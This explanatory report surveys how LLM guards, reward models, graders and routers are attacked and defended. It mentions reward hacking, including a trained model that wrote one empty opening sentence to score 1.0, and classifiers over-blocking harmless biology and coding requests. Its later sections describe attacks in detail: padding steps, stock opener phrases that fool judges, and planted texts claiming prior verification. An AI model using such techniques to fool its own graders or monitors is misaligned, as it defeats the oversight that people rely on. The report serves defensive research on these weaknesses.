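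precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

The same guard's flags would be right 97% of the time if half the texts were attacks, 80% if one in ten were, and only about 3% if one in 1,000 were. If 1% of texts were attacks, the guard would have to flag no more than about 0.1% of clean texts for nine in ten of its flags to be right.

Whether 26% is good enough depends on what happens to the flagged texts. Checking 375 applications by hand is much less work than checking 10,000, and the checker would find almost all the attacks. Rejecting them automatically would turn away 277 honest applicants to stop 98 attacks.

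### Singapore's public-service guard

GovTech's study is useful because the agency runs the guard in production, as a central service for public-service chatbots. Le and colleagues collected 929 prompts. The 770 harmless ones came from real chatbot traffic, and the team deliberately included some that look like attacks, such as blunt instructions to reformat a table. The other 159 were attacks that an automated red-teaming program wrote and improved by trial and error.

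The guard is a general LLM with a detailed prompt. The model has to set aside any fictional or academic framing, classify what the user is really asking for, look for signs of a legitimate safety purpose and rate the possible harm. It then criticises its draft verdict and gives a final one with a confidence level. Software converts the answer into a score between 0 and 1, so each owner can choose how strict to be. The table uses a threshold of 0.5, and its counts are calculated from the published precision and recall.

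| Guard | Delay | Attacks caught, of 159 | False alarms, of 770 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 0.04 s | 25 | 37 | 22.6% |
| ProtectAI's classifier | 0.04 s | 63 | 133 | 35.5% |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion parameters) | 1.00 s | 86 | 74 | 53.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.53 s | 117 | 15 | 80.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, prompted | 1.52 s | 138 | 30 | 84.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 2.02 s | 146 | 37 | 85.4% |
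| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 5.88 s | 142 | 28 | 86.3% |
| GPT-5.1, prompted | 4.04 s | 125 | 3 | 87.1% |

The small classifiers were fast but nearly useless here. Prompt Guard's false alarms outnumbered the attacks it caught, although it had raised none on product listings. GovTech chose Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite for its chatbots because it was quick and almost as accurate as the best models.

Gemini's and GPT-5.1's F1 scores are less than three points apart, but Gemini raised ten times as many false alarms, while GPT-5.1 missed 13 more attacks. If 1% of prompts were attacks, about 18% of Gemini's flags would be correct, compared with roughly two thirds of GPT-5.1's. Both figures would be higher in ordinary traffic, because the test's harmless prompts included some designed to trigger false alarms. The estimate for GPT-5.1 is also based on only three false alarms.

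The study also reports an F1 of 12.0% for Amazon's commercial guard. The published figures imply that the guard flagged 767 of the 770 harmless prompts and missed 100 of the 159 attacks. It seems more likely that someone swapped the labels than that a commercial product performs this badly. With the labels reversed, the guard would have caught 100 attacks and flagged three harmless prompts, so the claim that GovTech's guard beats it by a wide margin needs checking.

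The test favours GovTech's prompt because the same team wrote the prompt and assembled the test set, and because the prompt has a category for exactly the kind of blunt instruction that the set uses as a trap. The attacks were developed against the chatbots, not the guard, so the results don't show how well the guard withstands text written to pass it.

### Several guards instead of one

Committees of models made attacks on LLM judges much less successful, so Le and colleagues tried them as guards. They took a weighted average of the scores from two, three or four models. Four of the ten pairs beat their better member, by 0.2 to 2.4 points of F1, and the other six did worse. Two of the ten trios beat the best pair they contained, and every group of four did worse than its best trio. The best trio reached 90.1%, against 88.0% for GPT-5.1 alone. The test included only 159 attacks, so a few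 prompts could account for differences this small.

In *CourtGuard*, Wu and Maslowski (2025) had one model argue that a prompt is an injection, another argue that it is harmless, and a third decide. They compared this with a single model that decides alone, using three models small enough to run on a local computer. The attacks were 5,000 emails from a public injection contest. To measure false alarms, they used 330 harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks.

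| Model | Attacks caught: alone | Attacks caught: court | Harmless prompts passed: alone | Harmless prompts passed: court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 95.7% | 73.8% | 58.5% | 73.6% |
| Llama-3.3-8B | 59.8% | 14.9% | 90.6% | 94.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 17.4% | 25.6% | 99.1% | 99.1% |

With Gemma and Llama, the court raised fewer false alarms than a single model but missed many more attacks. An owner could probably get a similar result by raising a single model's threshold, without running three. Wu and Maslowski conclude that the single model is the better detector overall, though Gemma on its own still flagged more than 40% of harmless prompts that contained suspicious words. Both the court and the single model can also take several seconds on a local computer, whereas Wu and Maslowski cite about 0.02 seconds for a small trained classifier.

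### Anthropic's layered classifiers

The most heavily tested guards are meant to stop chatbots from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They screen for a dangerous subject, which is easier to distinguish from ordinary text than a slightly inflated CV is. But they show what a well-funded developer can achieve against people paid to get text past them.

Anthropic's first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate classifiers for input and output. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a list of rules about what to allow and what to block. According to its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. They also used 23.7% more computing and led to refusals in an additional 0.38%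 of 5,000 sampled real conversations, or about 19.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four later systems. Paid testers tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions, and a single attack that worked on more than five of the questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability. For an attack to work on a question, the answer had to meet at least half as many grading criteria as an unguarded model's answer.

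| System | Computing, relative to separate classifiers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

In the cascade, a cheap classifier screens everything and passes about 10% of the traffic to a better one. The last system replaces the cheap classifier with a *linear probe*, which reads the main model's internal activations instead of the text. For each token, it computes

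σ(w · a + b),

where a is the list of activations, w and b are learned weights, and σ turns the result into a probability. The main model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters, against 8 billion operations for a separate small classifier. The probe smooths its scores over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word doesn't set it off.

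In production, the probe escalated 5.5% of traffic to an exchange classifier, and the final score weighted the probe and the classifier about equally. Escalation eases the base-rate problem because a false alarm at the first stage uses a little extra computing but doesn't block the user. The system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running the model.

A probe also reduces the mismatch between how the guard and the model interpret text, because it uses the model's own processing of that text. Anthropic argues that internal activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than outputs. On about 7,000 stored attack conversations, the probe did nearly as well as the separate classifier, and the two made different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often. Scorer owners who rent a model through an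 online service can't build a probe because they can't access the model's activations.

The robustness figures are based on very few vulnerabilities. Testers found only one in the last system, so a second would have doubled its rate, and the counts in the table are too small to show which of the three newer systems is the most robust. Together, those three systems had 8 vulnerabilities in about 993,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for separate classifiers, which is reasonable evidence of progress. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system without finding a universal jailbreak, one attack that works on all eight questions. According to a footnote, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

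Most of the 87% drop in refusals that Anthropic reports, from 0.38% to 0.05%, doesn't come from the new design. The separate classifiers in the new comparison already refused only 0.073%. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the system ran on real traffic without blocking anyone.

### False alarms in a product

An average refusal rate is also a poor measure of how a classifier affects people whose work is close to the forbidden subject. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and made this margin much larger than for any earlier model. After researchers at Amazon reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic retrained the classifier, which now blocks that technique in over 99%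 of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Fable 5 also launched with safeguards that cover work on developing the most advanced LLMs. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that with those safeguards, "users may experience more false positives as we refine these classifiers".

Anthropic initially blocked almost all biology requests. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts, produced new training examples and retrained it. Interventions fell by about 85%, so most of the earlier ones had been avoidable, although Anthropic still blocks professional research in fields such as virology. Blocked requests go to a less capable model, so a user whose request is blocked by mistake still gets an answer, but a somewhat worse one.

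The next version followed in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in its coding tool, and no critical-severity jailbreak in tests that included two outside organisations. Part of that reduction comes from a policy change that lets the model search for software vulnerabilities, so the 60% doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifier became. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the earlier interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

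Guards on other scorers would probably be just as uneven in their mistakes. A security specialist whose CV describes work on prompt injection is more likely to be wrongly rejected than an accountant, because the CV contains the same words that made Gemma flag harmless prompts.

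## What happens when a reward model chooses or steers the answer?

A guard classifier can only block an answer, but a reward model in a running product also influences which answer the user gets. The system uses the reward model's scores to choose among drafts or to guide the writing of a single one.

### Three ways to use the scores

Best-of-n generates n drafts for a prompt and returns the one the reward model scores highest, so *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as using the reward model as a reranker. The method needs no extra training and works with almost any language model. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) proved that well-tuned best-of-n is optimal for achieving a high win rate, the share of comparisons that its answers win. The proof assumes that both the language model and the reward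 model meet a minimum quality, which a reward model under attack may not.

Step-by-step search uses a reward model before the answer is complete. The language model proposes several versions of the next step, a process reward model scores them, and the search continues from the best. Wu's survey of reward models describes variants including beam search, which keeps a few partial answers at once, and tree search, which can return to an earlier step.

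Token-level guidance intervenes at every word. In a common form, the system picks the token v that maximises

log p(v | x, y) + w · r(x, y + v),

where y is the answer so far, p the language model's probability for the token, and w the weight of the reward. This is slow if the reward model has to score each candidate token separately, so some newer reward models score all of them in one pass.

Token-level guidance gives a manipulated reward model more power than best-of-n does. Best-of-n can only return a draft that the language model wrote unaided, whereas guidance can push the language model towards words it would rarely choose. Suppose the language model gives one token a probability of 50% and another 0.1%. The natural logarithms of these probabilities differ by 6.2, so with w = 1 the reward model can reverse the choice by scoring the unlikely token more than 6.2 points higher. Owners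 can limit this by considering only the language model's few most likely tokens.

### How outside text reaches the reward model

The reward model reads the prompt and the draft, and planted text can arrive through either. The prompt contains the user's message and, in systems that search the web, often the retrieved pages. Text planted in the prompt is the same for every draft, so if it only changes every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same and the attack fails. The text has to change which drafts the reward model prefers, for instance by asserting that a good answer names a particular product.

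A planted sentence can reach the reward model more directly through the drafts. If the language model quotes or paraphrases the sentence in some drafts but not others, the sentence can change their ranking, even if the reward model never receives the page it came from.

Agents, which are systems that act over many steps, expose their scorers to much more outside text. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model compares whole trajectories, the records of everything an agent did and saw during a task. These can include web pages, files and the output of other programs. The model reads two trajectories at a time and grades each on a 20-point scale. The software averages the possible grades, weighted by the probability the model gives to each, and runs a tournament to find the best trajectory.

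The averaging breaks ties, which a judge that returns single grades produced in 27% of comparisons on a benchmark of command-line tasks. But it may also help an attacker, because a small change in score that rounding would have hidden can now decide between two similar trajectories.

### When selection multiplies a rare mistake

Suppose each draft repeats some planted text with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and the reward model always prefers a draft that contains it. Best-of-n then returns a clean answer only if all n drafts are clean, so the probability of a corrupted answer is

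1 − 0.9ⁿ.

If the reward model instead always prefers a clean draft, the answer is corrupted only if every draft is, which has probability 0.1ⁿ.

| Drafts | Prefers planted text | Indifferent | Prefers clean text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 8 | 57% | 10% | practically 0% |
| 32 | 97% | 10% | practically 0% |

The same procedure can therefore be a good defence or make a rare mistake almost certain, depending on how the reward model scores the planted text. The 57% and 97% are upper limits, however, because the drafts all answer the same prompt and may draw on the same page, so they are not independent. In the extreme case, the planted text appears in every draft for one prompt in ten and in no drafts for the others, and the corruption rate stays at 10% no matter how many drafts the system generates.

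Step-by-step search gives the planted text more chances to enter the answer. If an answer has ten steps and each proposed step repeats the text with probability 0.02, an answer written without search is corrupted about 18% of the time. With four candidates per step and a reward model that always scores the planted text highest, the probability rises to 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. All later steps also build on any corrupted step.

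Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, measured the protective and harmful effects with agents on test versions of a shopping site, a classifieds site and a forum. One agent used tree search, in which GPT-4o proposed up to three actions and a scorer called a value function chose among them by estimating how promising each was. The attacker was a seller who could change only the picture in their own listing. Tiny changes to its pixels made a separate captioning model describe the picture in the attacker's words, and the agent received this caption as text. The experimenters controlled which components received the altered caption.

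| Components that read the attacker's text | Attacker's goal achieved |
|---|---|
| Action model, with no value function in the system | 31% |
| Action model only | 26% |
| Action model and value function | 38% |
| Value function only | 8% |

A value function that read only clean text blocked some of the attacks, and one that read the attacker's text made more of them succeed. The set has 200 tasks, so the differences from 31% are about 10 and 14 tasks, and their size is uncertain. But a second type of agent, in which an evaluator reviews the finished attempt and can ask for another, gave almost the same figures (25%, 36% and 8%). In an ordinary product, both components would probably read the same page, as in the condition where more attacks succeeded.

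The 8% is the most surprising result because the model proposing the actions never received the attacker's text. Search makes an agent consider actions it would not normally take, and the manipulated value function sometimes picked one that served the attacker.

### Last step, average or minimum

The owner of a process reward model has to combine its step scores into one score for the whole solution, and *Reward Under Attack* suggests that how they do this matters. The optimised tokens described earlier also worked on new problems against Skywork-1.5B, the smallest model, but the larger models resisted them.

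| Process reward model | Rule | Score on solutions used in the search | Score on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | last step | 0.24 → 0.95 | 0.31 → 0.92 |
| Skywork-7B | last step | 0.29 → 0.35 | 0.32 → 0.38 |
| Qwen-7B | minimum | 0.66 → 0.44 | 0.29 → 0.25 |

These figures are for 100 tokens, and each average covers only eight solutions. The introduction to *Reward Under Attack* presents rewards above 0.9 as a general finding, but only the smallest model reached them. Qwen-7B scored the solutions lower with the tokens than without, so the search found nothing useful, but a better search might succeed.

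The rule for combining step scores could make a difference. Suppose a solution has three steps that score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, with the second scoring low because it contains an error. Using the last step's score gives 0.9 despite the error, while the average is 0.67 and the minimum is 0.2. If an attacker adds two harmless steps that each score 0.95, such as restatements of the result, the last-step score rises to 0.95 and the average to 0.78, but the minimum stays at 0.2.

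Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, give the general formula. If a solution has k steps with average score r̄, adding m steps with average score ū changes the overall average by

m / (k + m) · (ū − r̄).

Padding therefore raises the average whenever it scores better than the rest of the solution. It can never raise the minimum.

They also tested this on Qwen-7B, the model that had resisted the optimised tokens. They took correct solutions to school mathematics problems, changed the final answer to a wrong one and edited the text in various ways. An edit succeeded if the wrong solution scored higher than the correct one. When they averaged the step scores, 44 edits succeeded, with a maximum gain of 0.294, but only one succeeded when they used the lowest step score instead. Harmless filler worked as well as false claims to have checked the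 answer. On harder problems, 41 edits succeeded with the average, with a maximum gain of 0.232. With the lowest score, 19 still succeeded, but the maximum gain was only 0.020.

This is better evidence for using the minimum than the comparison of Skywork with Qwen, because only the rule changed. The Skywork and Qwen models also differ in what their developers trained them to predict. But even with averaging, at least one edit succeeded on only 17% of the problems in the test on school problems, and an edit raised the score by more than 0.1 on only 4%.

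Using the minimum step score doesn't protect against an attacker who can rewrite the weakest step or insert text before it. A process reward model scores each step based partly on the text before it, which is why the Qwen test in *Reward Under Attack* put the tokens between the question and the solution.

Scoring an answer by its lowest-scoring step also favours short answers, because each additional step is another chance to get a low score. When the same researchers used Qwen's scores to train a small language model, the model learned to write only an opening sentence with no mathematics in it. That single harmless step avoided a low score, so the reward rose to 1.0 while accuracy fell to zero.

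*Reward Under Attack* concludes that current process reward models detect fluency instead of checking reasoning. This seems too strong for Qwen-7B, whose scores fell by 0.85 on average when the numbers in the question no longer matched the solution, and by 0.78 when the solution contained an invented assumption. The conclusion better fits Skywork-7B, whose scores fell by 0.45 and 0.15 in the same two cases.

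### Graders that accept empty answers

Generative reward models, which write their verdict in words, can also reward responses that contain no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered this when a training run collapsed, as they describe in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. The model in training had started to write only short phrases that would normally introduce a solution, and the grader kept marking them as correct.

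They then tested the problem systematically by giving each grader a question, the correct reference answer and a response, and asking whether the response matched the reference. None of the ten test responses contained an answer. Some were a blank space or a single punctuation mark, and others were stock opening phrases in four languages. The table shows how often graders accepted these responses across five sets of questions, and the highest acceptance rate for any one response on any one set.

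| Grader | Average accepted | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as a grader | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The review by Al Masoud and colleagues reports rates of up to 80–90% and lists GPT-4o, o1 and Claude-4 among the affected models, but none of those three exceeded 58%. All the general models in the table are several generations old.

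To build the repaired grader, Master-RM-7B, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini solve 20,000 problems and kept only the first sentence of each solution. They labelled these fragments as wrong, added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples, and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the whole set. Master-RM-7B agreed with people about as well as the grader trained without the fragments, so it had not simply become stricter.

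Most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples. Training on those alone, as other researchers had already done, cut the average from 12.6% to 1.1%, and adding the fragments cut it to 0.1%. Adding the fragments mattered more for the worst case, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. A larger version of the repaired grader accepted up to 5.4%, so the claim that these graders are immune to all the attacks is slightly too strong.

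Two easier remedies had mixed results. Asking the grader to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the average for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%. Removing the question from the prompt, so that the grader sees only the response and the reference answer, worked very well in mathematics. On one set of school problems, the rate for Qwen2.5-72B fell from 87.6% to zero. It helped much less on general reasoning questions (62.3% to 50.1%), where a grader often needs the question to understand the answer.

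These graders are given the correct answer, which a system choosing among drafts for a user normally doesn't have. Developers use them mainly for training, so the rates are weak evidence about best-of-n in a product. The rates are more relevant to automatic marking with an answer key, where a student writes the text being graded and doesn't need to influence another model first.

### Training on successful attacks

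Zhao and colleagues knew which kind of response to add to the training data. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, automated the search for such responses with a method called Adv-RM. They train a language model to attack one reward model, R₁, while a second one, R₂, serves as a rough check on quality. For each response, the attacking model receives the reward

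R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ > T, and R₁ − C otherwise.

T is the average score that R₁ gives to normal responses to the same prompt. λ is usually greater than 1, and C is a constant large enough that the second case is always worse than the first. The attacking model therefore learns to write responses that R₁ rates above average and R₂ rates very poorly.

Adv-RM succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters. In a test with smaller reward models, it succeeded on all 128 unseen prompts under the stricter of two criteria. Two older methods, which replace words with synonyms or change a text's style, never succeeded under that criterion, even though they had 50 attempts per prompt and Adv-RM had four.

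The reward models gave high scores to responses without punctuation and to responses with random text in the middle. The high scores for random text are worrying for best-of-n, because a draft that copies an irrelevant planted passage looks much like those responses.

To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired about 1,000 of these bad responses with good ones, added the pairs to the original training data and trained the model again from scratch. They then attacked the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. A language model could also be trained on the repaired model's scores for three times as many steps before it began to exploit them.

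However, the training data will contain few examples of weaknesses that both reward models share, because the attacking model gets little reward for a response that fools both: a high score from R₂ counts against it. Shared weaknesses are likely when the two models are trained on the same data, and in the smaller test R₁ and R₂ differed only in the random order of the examples. The attack's failure after two rounds also shows resistance only to this method of attack.

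Shihab and Afrin found similar limits when they repaired Qwen-7B by training it on successful padding attacks. New attacks succeeded on 8 in 54 problems before the repair and on 2 to 4 in 54 after it, but the largest gain was still more than half its original size. Training on randomly chosen attacks worked as well as training on their carefully varied collection. All the successful attacks were of one kind, so the test doesn't show whether the repair would help against other kinds.

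### Hedging against the highest score

Choosing the highest-scoring draft can go wrong even without an attacker. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item. The more drafts a system generates, the more likely it is that the chosen one scored highest because of an error by the reward model. As the number of drafts, n, increases, the true quality of the chosen draft typically rises at first and later falls.

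Their remedy is to rely less on the top score. One method is *soft best-of-n*, which chooses draft i with probability

e^(λrᵢ) / Σ e^(λrⱼ), summed over all n drafts.

When λ is 0, every draft has the same chance of being chosen. As λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. Another method keeps ordinary best-of-n but limits n, the number of drafts. Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under common conditions, average true quality has at most one turning point as n increases, so the best setting is easy to find. Their program HedgeTune finds it, but it needs a sample of drafts that have both reward model scores and true scores, which can come from people or a much more expensive model.

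One experiment used 60,000 responses to a single prompt and a reward model deliberately made wrong about only the 5% it scored highest. The probability that best-of-n picks from that 5% is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which reaches 92% with 50 drafts. From about 50 drafts onward, soft best-of-n with the best λ gave answers with about 10% more true reward than best-of-n.

Later work is more cautious. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft best-of-n with 75 candidate actions in models that control robots. The better settings scored about 8 to 9 points higher than no steering, but no single setting was best for every type of error and both measures of success. The study describes the protection as modest. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes scoring unusual responses pessimistically, on the view that reward models fail mainly on text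 unlike their training data. It criticises an earlier method of this kind for also rejecting better answers that are only slightly unusual.

Hedging suits ordinary errors because they follow a pattern that the owner can measure in advance. But an attacker can write new text after the owner has chosen λ or n, and the calibration sample will not contain it. In the example with a 10% chance per draft, every extra draft makes corruption more likely, so the best number of drafts might be one, but the owner would still be using the larger number that worked on clean text.

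A large enough score also defeats soft selection. If seven clean drafts each score 0 and a planted one scores 2, soft best-of-n with λ = 1 returns the planted draft 51% of the time. If the planted draft scores 5, that rises to 95%. In the gibberish experiment, the score gap between nonsense and a good answer averaged 26 points, and with a gap that large, a clean draft would almost never be chosen. HedgeTune converts scores to percentiles for calibration. Doing the same in the running system would cap the planted draft's advantage, but even choosing at random would return a corrupted draft 10% of the time in the earlier example.

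Pessimism may work better against optimised tokens or nonsense, which look unusual, than against planted text that makes a fluent false claim.

### Products in use and model routers

Nobody appears to have documented an attack on a reward model that chooses or steers answers in a deployed product. Such an attack would be hard to notice, because the user sees only the chosen draft, not its score or the rejected drafts. The experiments on process reward models, graders and Adv-RM all took place in laboratories, where the experimenters could give the scorer any text they liked. None of these experiments measured how often a retrieved page gets such text into a draft.

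The agent experiment by Wu and colleagues came closest to real use, because the attacker controlled only one listing. But the sites were test copies, and the image attack required access to the captioning model's weights.

The evidence from products is better for *model routers*, which score a query before any model has answered it. A router estimates how difficult the query is, then sends it to a cheap model or an expensive one. In *Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025), Shafran, Schuster and colleagues found token sequences that a user can add to almost any query to send it to the expensive model. The attack worked on several open-source and commercial routers, including in black-box tests. It didn't make the answers worse, and the sequences could look natural enough to get past a perplexity filter. *RerouteGuard* (2026) reports attack success rates close to 90% for two of the four routers it tested.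 It also examines the reverse attack, in which added text sends a query to the cheaper, weaker model.

Routers are easier to attack than reward models because the user writes the text that the router scores. Customers who pay a flat price also have a simple motive, since fooling the router gets them the expensive model for every question at the owner's expense.

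## Does labelling text as untrusted protect the scorer?

Someone who rents a scorer through an online service usually can't retrain it but can change its prompt. The easiest defence is therefore to label which part of the input comes from an outsider, in the hope that the model will judge that text without following any instructions in it.

### Ways to mark text as data

*Delimiters* are symbols placed before and after the outside text, usually with an instruction not to obey anything between them. The Microsoft paper *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) treats them as the starting point for *spotlighting*, which changes the outside text so that the model can recognise it. *Datamarking*, another form of spotlighting, repeats a special symbol throughout the text, so the middle of a long document is labelled too. *Encoding* converts the text into a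 code such as base64, which the model has to decode before it can judge the text.

Spotlighting may work mainly by disrupting the attack's wording, rather than by showing the model which text is untrusted. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a test on emails with a marker inserted every eight characters. The markers helped mainly by breaking the attack's words into unusual tokens, which made the model less likely to react to them. The model's email summaries stayed mostly as good as before, but the markers may reduce a judge's accuracy more, because a grade can depend on exact wording. In RobustJudge, splitting the text into different tokens badly distorted the judge's normal scores, and delimiters stopped almost no attacks.

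*Message roles* use the instruction hierarchy, in which system messages outrank user messages and tool results. The owner puts the grading instructions in the system message and the outside text in a user message or tool result. OpenAI trained GPT-4o mini to follow this ranking, and other developers have since adopted it.

With *written warnings*, the owner tells the model that the text may be designed to manipulate the verdict. In *prompt sandwiching*, a related method, the owner repeats the task after the outside text to keep the model on it.

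Tests with a fixed list of attacks overstate how well such labels work. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested spotlighting and sandwiching on AgentDojo, a set of office tasks for AI assistants. The benchmark's own attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but a program that kept revising its attacks against each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. One successful text presented the attacker's task as a step that the user's task required, so repeating the user's task, as sandwiching does, didn't help. These assistants were carrying out tasks rather than grading, so the 95% figure doesn't apply directly to scorers.

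### The comparison with databases

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem back to early payphones. The network signalled that a caller had hung up by sending a 2,600-hertz tone over the same line as the voice. A toy whistle from a cereal box produced that tone, so callers could imitate the signal and phone for free. Phone companies eventually moved the signals to a separate channel. Parameterised queries similarly separate commands from data in databases, and the paper proposes giving language models two inputs, one for instructions and one for data.

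David C doubts that LLMs can ever separate instructions from data as strictly as databases do, but he accepts that marking the data makes attacks harder and that even simple XML tags can help. He still wants owners to treat the remaining risk as permanent and to avoid using LLMs for any job that can't tolerate it. He prefers to compare an LLM to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone without its privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers LLMs inherently confusable.

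The two positions are partly about different steps. Ordinary software can guarantee that no outsider writes the reserved symbol that separates instructions from data, because it can delete every copy from the outsider's text before the model receives it. A database also guarantees that it never executes a parameter, but whether a language model follows instructions placed in the data depends on its training.

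*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) shows what labelling would achieve if the second guarantee existed. The system puts each résumé inside a fence of reserved markers and tells the model never to obey anything within it. In a test on 72 résumés with planted instructions, all the attacks worked without a defence, 16.7% worked against three filters, and none worked against the fence. But the screener was a simple program written to obey commands outside the fence and ignore those inside it, so the zero follows from the test's design. Barach acknowledges this, expects real models to respect a fence only imperfectly, and says that testing them is the most valuable next step.

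### Seven judges and five layouts

David Gros and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, ran an experiment of that kind on real models in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026). OpenAI's published rules for its models say that tool results have no authority, so a fake tool result seems a natural place to put text that a model should not obey. Gros and Gleave wrote prompts containing a fake record of the model calling a tool to fetch the candidate's answer, with the answer as the tool's result. They expected this to make judges more robust.

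They tested five layouts. One puts everything in a single user message, and another moves the grading instructions to the system message. A third also moves the judged text into the fake tool result. The last two add a written warning to the second and third layouts.

The judges had three tasks. In the first, they used the right answer to mark answers to school mathematics problems as correct or incorrect. An attack succeeded if the judge marked a text without any solution as correct. In the second, they rated answers from 1 to 10, and an attack succeeded if it scored at least 5. In the third, they compared two answers, and an attack succeeded if the judge preferred the attacker's text to an answer by OpenAI's o3-mini.

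A layout can look safe because nobody has attacked it hard enough, so Gros and Gleave tested every layout with the same attack search. A language model proposed a text, received its success rate on 20 questions and some of the judge's replies, and tried again, for seven rounds. Three attacking models each ran this search six times for every combination of judge, task and layout. Gros and Gleave then tested the best text from each search on 60 new questions.

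The table gives the average success rates for grading mathematics.

| Judge | One message | Separate system message | Tool wrapper | System message with warning | Tool wrapper with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 43% | 60% | 2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71% | 75% | 97% | 65% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58% | 66% | 91% | 36% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 57% | 91% | 52% | 85% |
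| Gemma-4-26B | 48% | 26% | 53% | 34% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-flash | 50% | 52% | 80% | 36% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89% | 91% | 100% | 81% | 99% |

Across all three tasks, Gros and Gleave made 60 comparisons between a layout with the tool wrapper and one without it. The wrapper made attacks clearly more successful in 29 comparisons and clearly less successful in one, and the other 30 were inconclusive. Chance alone would produce one or two clear results in each direction, so it could explain the one decrease, for Gemma on mathematics, but not the 29 increases. The 29 are not fully independent, because each wrapper result is used in two comparisons. Nine of them also come from Qwen3-8B, the weakest judge. On the comparison task, the wrapper also made that model worse at judging honest answers, raising the rate at which a weaker answer beat a stronger one from 16% to 33%.

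The averages understate the danger from a persistent attacker, who can repeat the search and keep the best text. With GPT-5.4 and the tool wrapper, the best quarter of searches produced texts that passed at least 97% of the time.

Few other judges benefited from a written warning as much as GPT-5.4, with its 2% attack success rate. Over all tasks and judges, adding the warning clearly lowered the success rate in 7 of 42 comparisons and raised it in 3. Without the tool wrapper, it clearly helped only two judges on mathematics, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 lost the benefit when the text came from a tool. Attacks then succeeded 63% of the time, despite warnings in both the system message and the tool's description.

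### Do models believe their tools?

The texts that succeeded on mathematics usually repeated the desired verdict and then claimed that a check had already confirmed the answer, or posed as an authority. Gros and Gleave conjecture that such claims are more convincing in a tool result because, in training, the output of a search engine or a calculation is usually more reliable than what the user says or what the model remembers. A model could thus learn to treat tool results as facts, although it should not follow instructions in them. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

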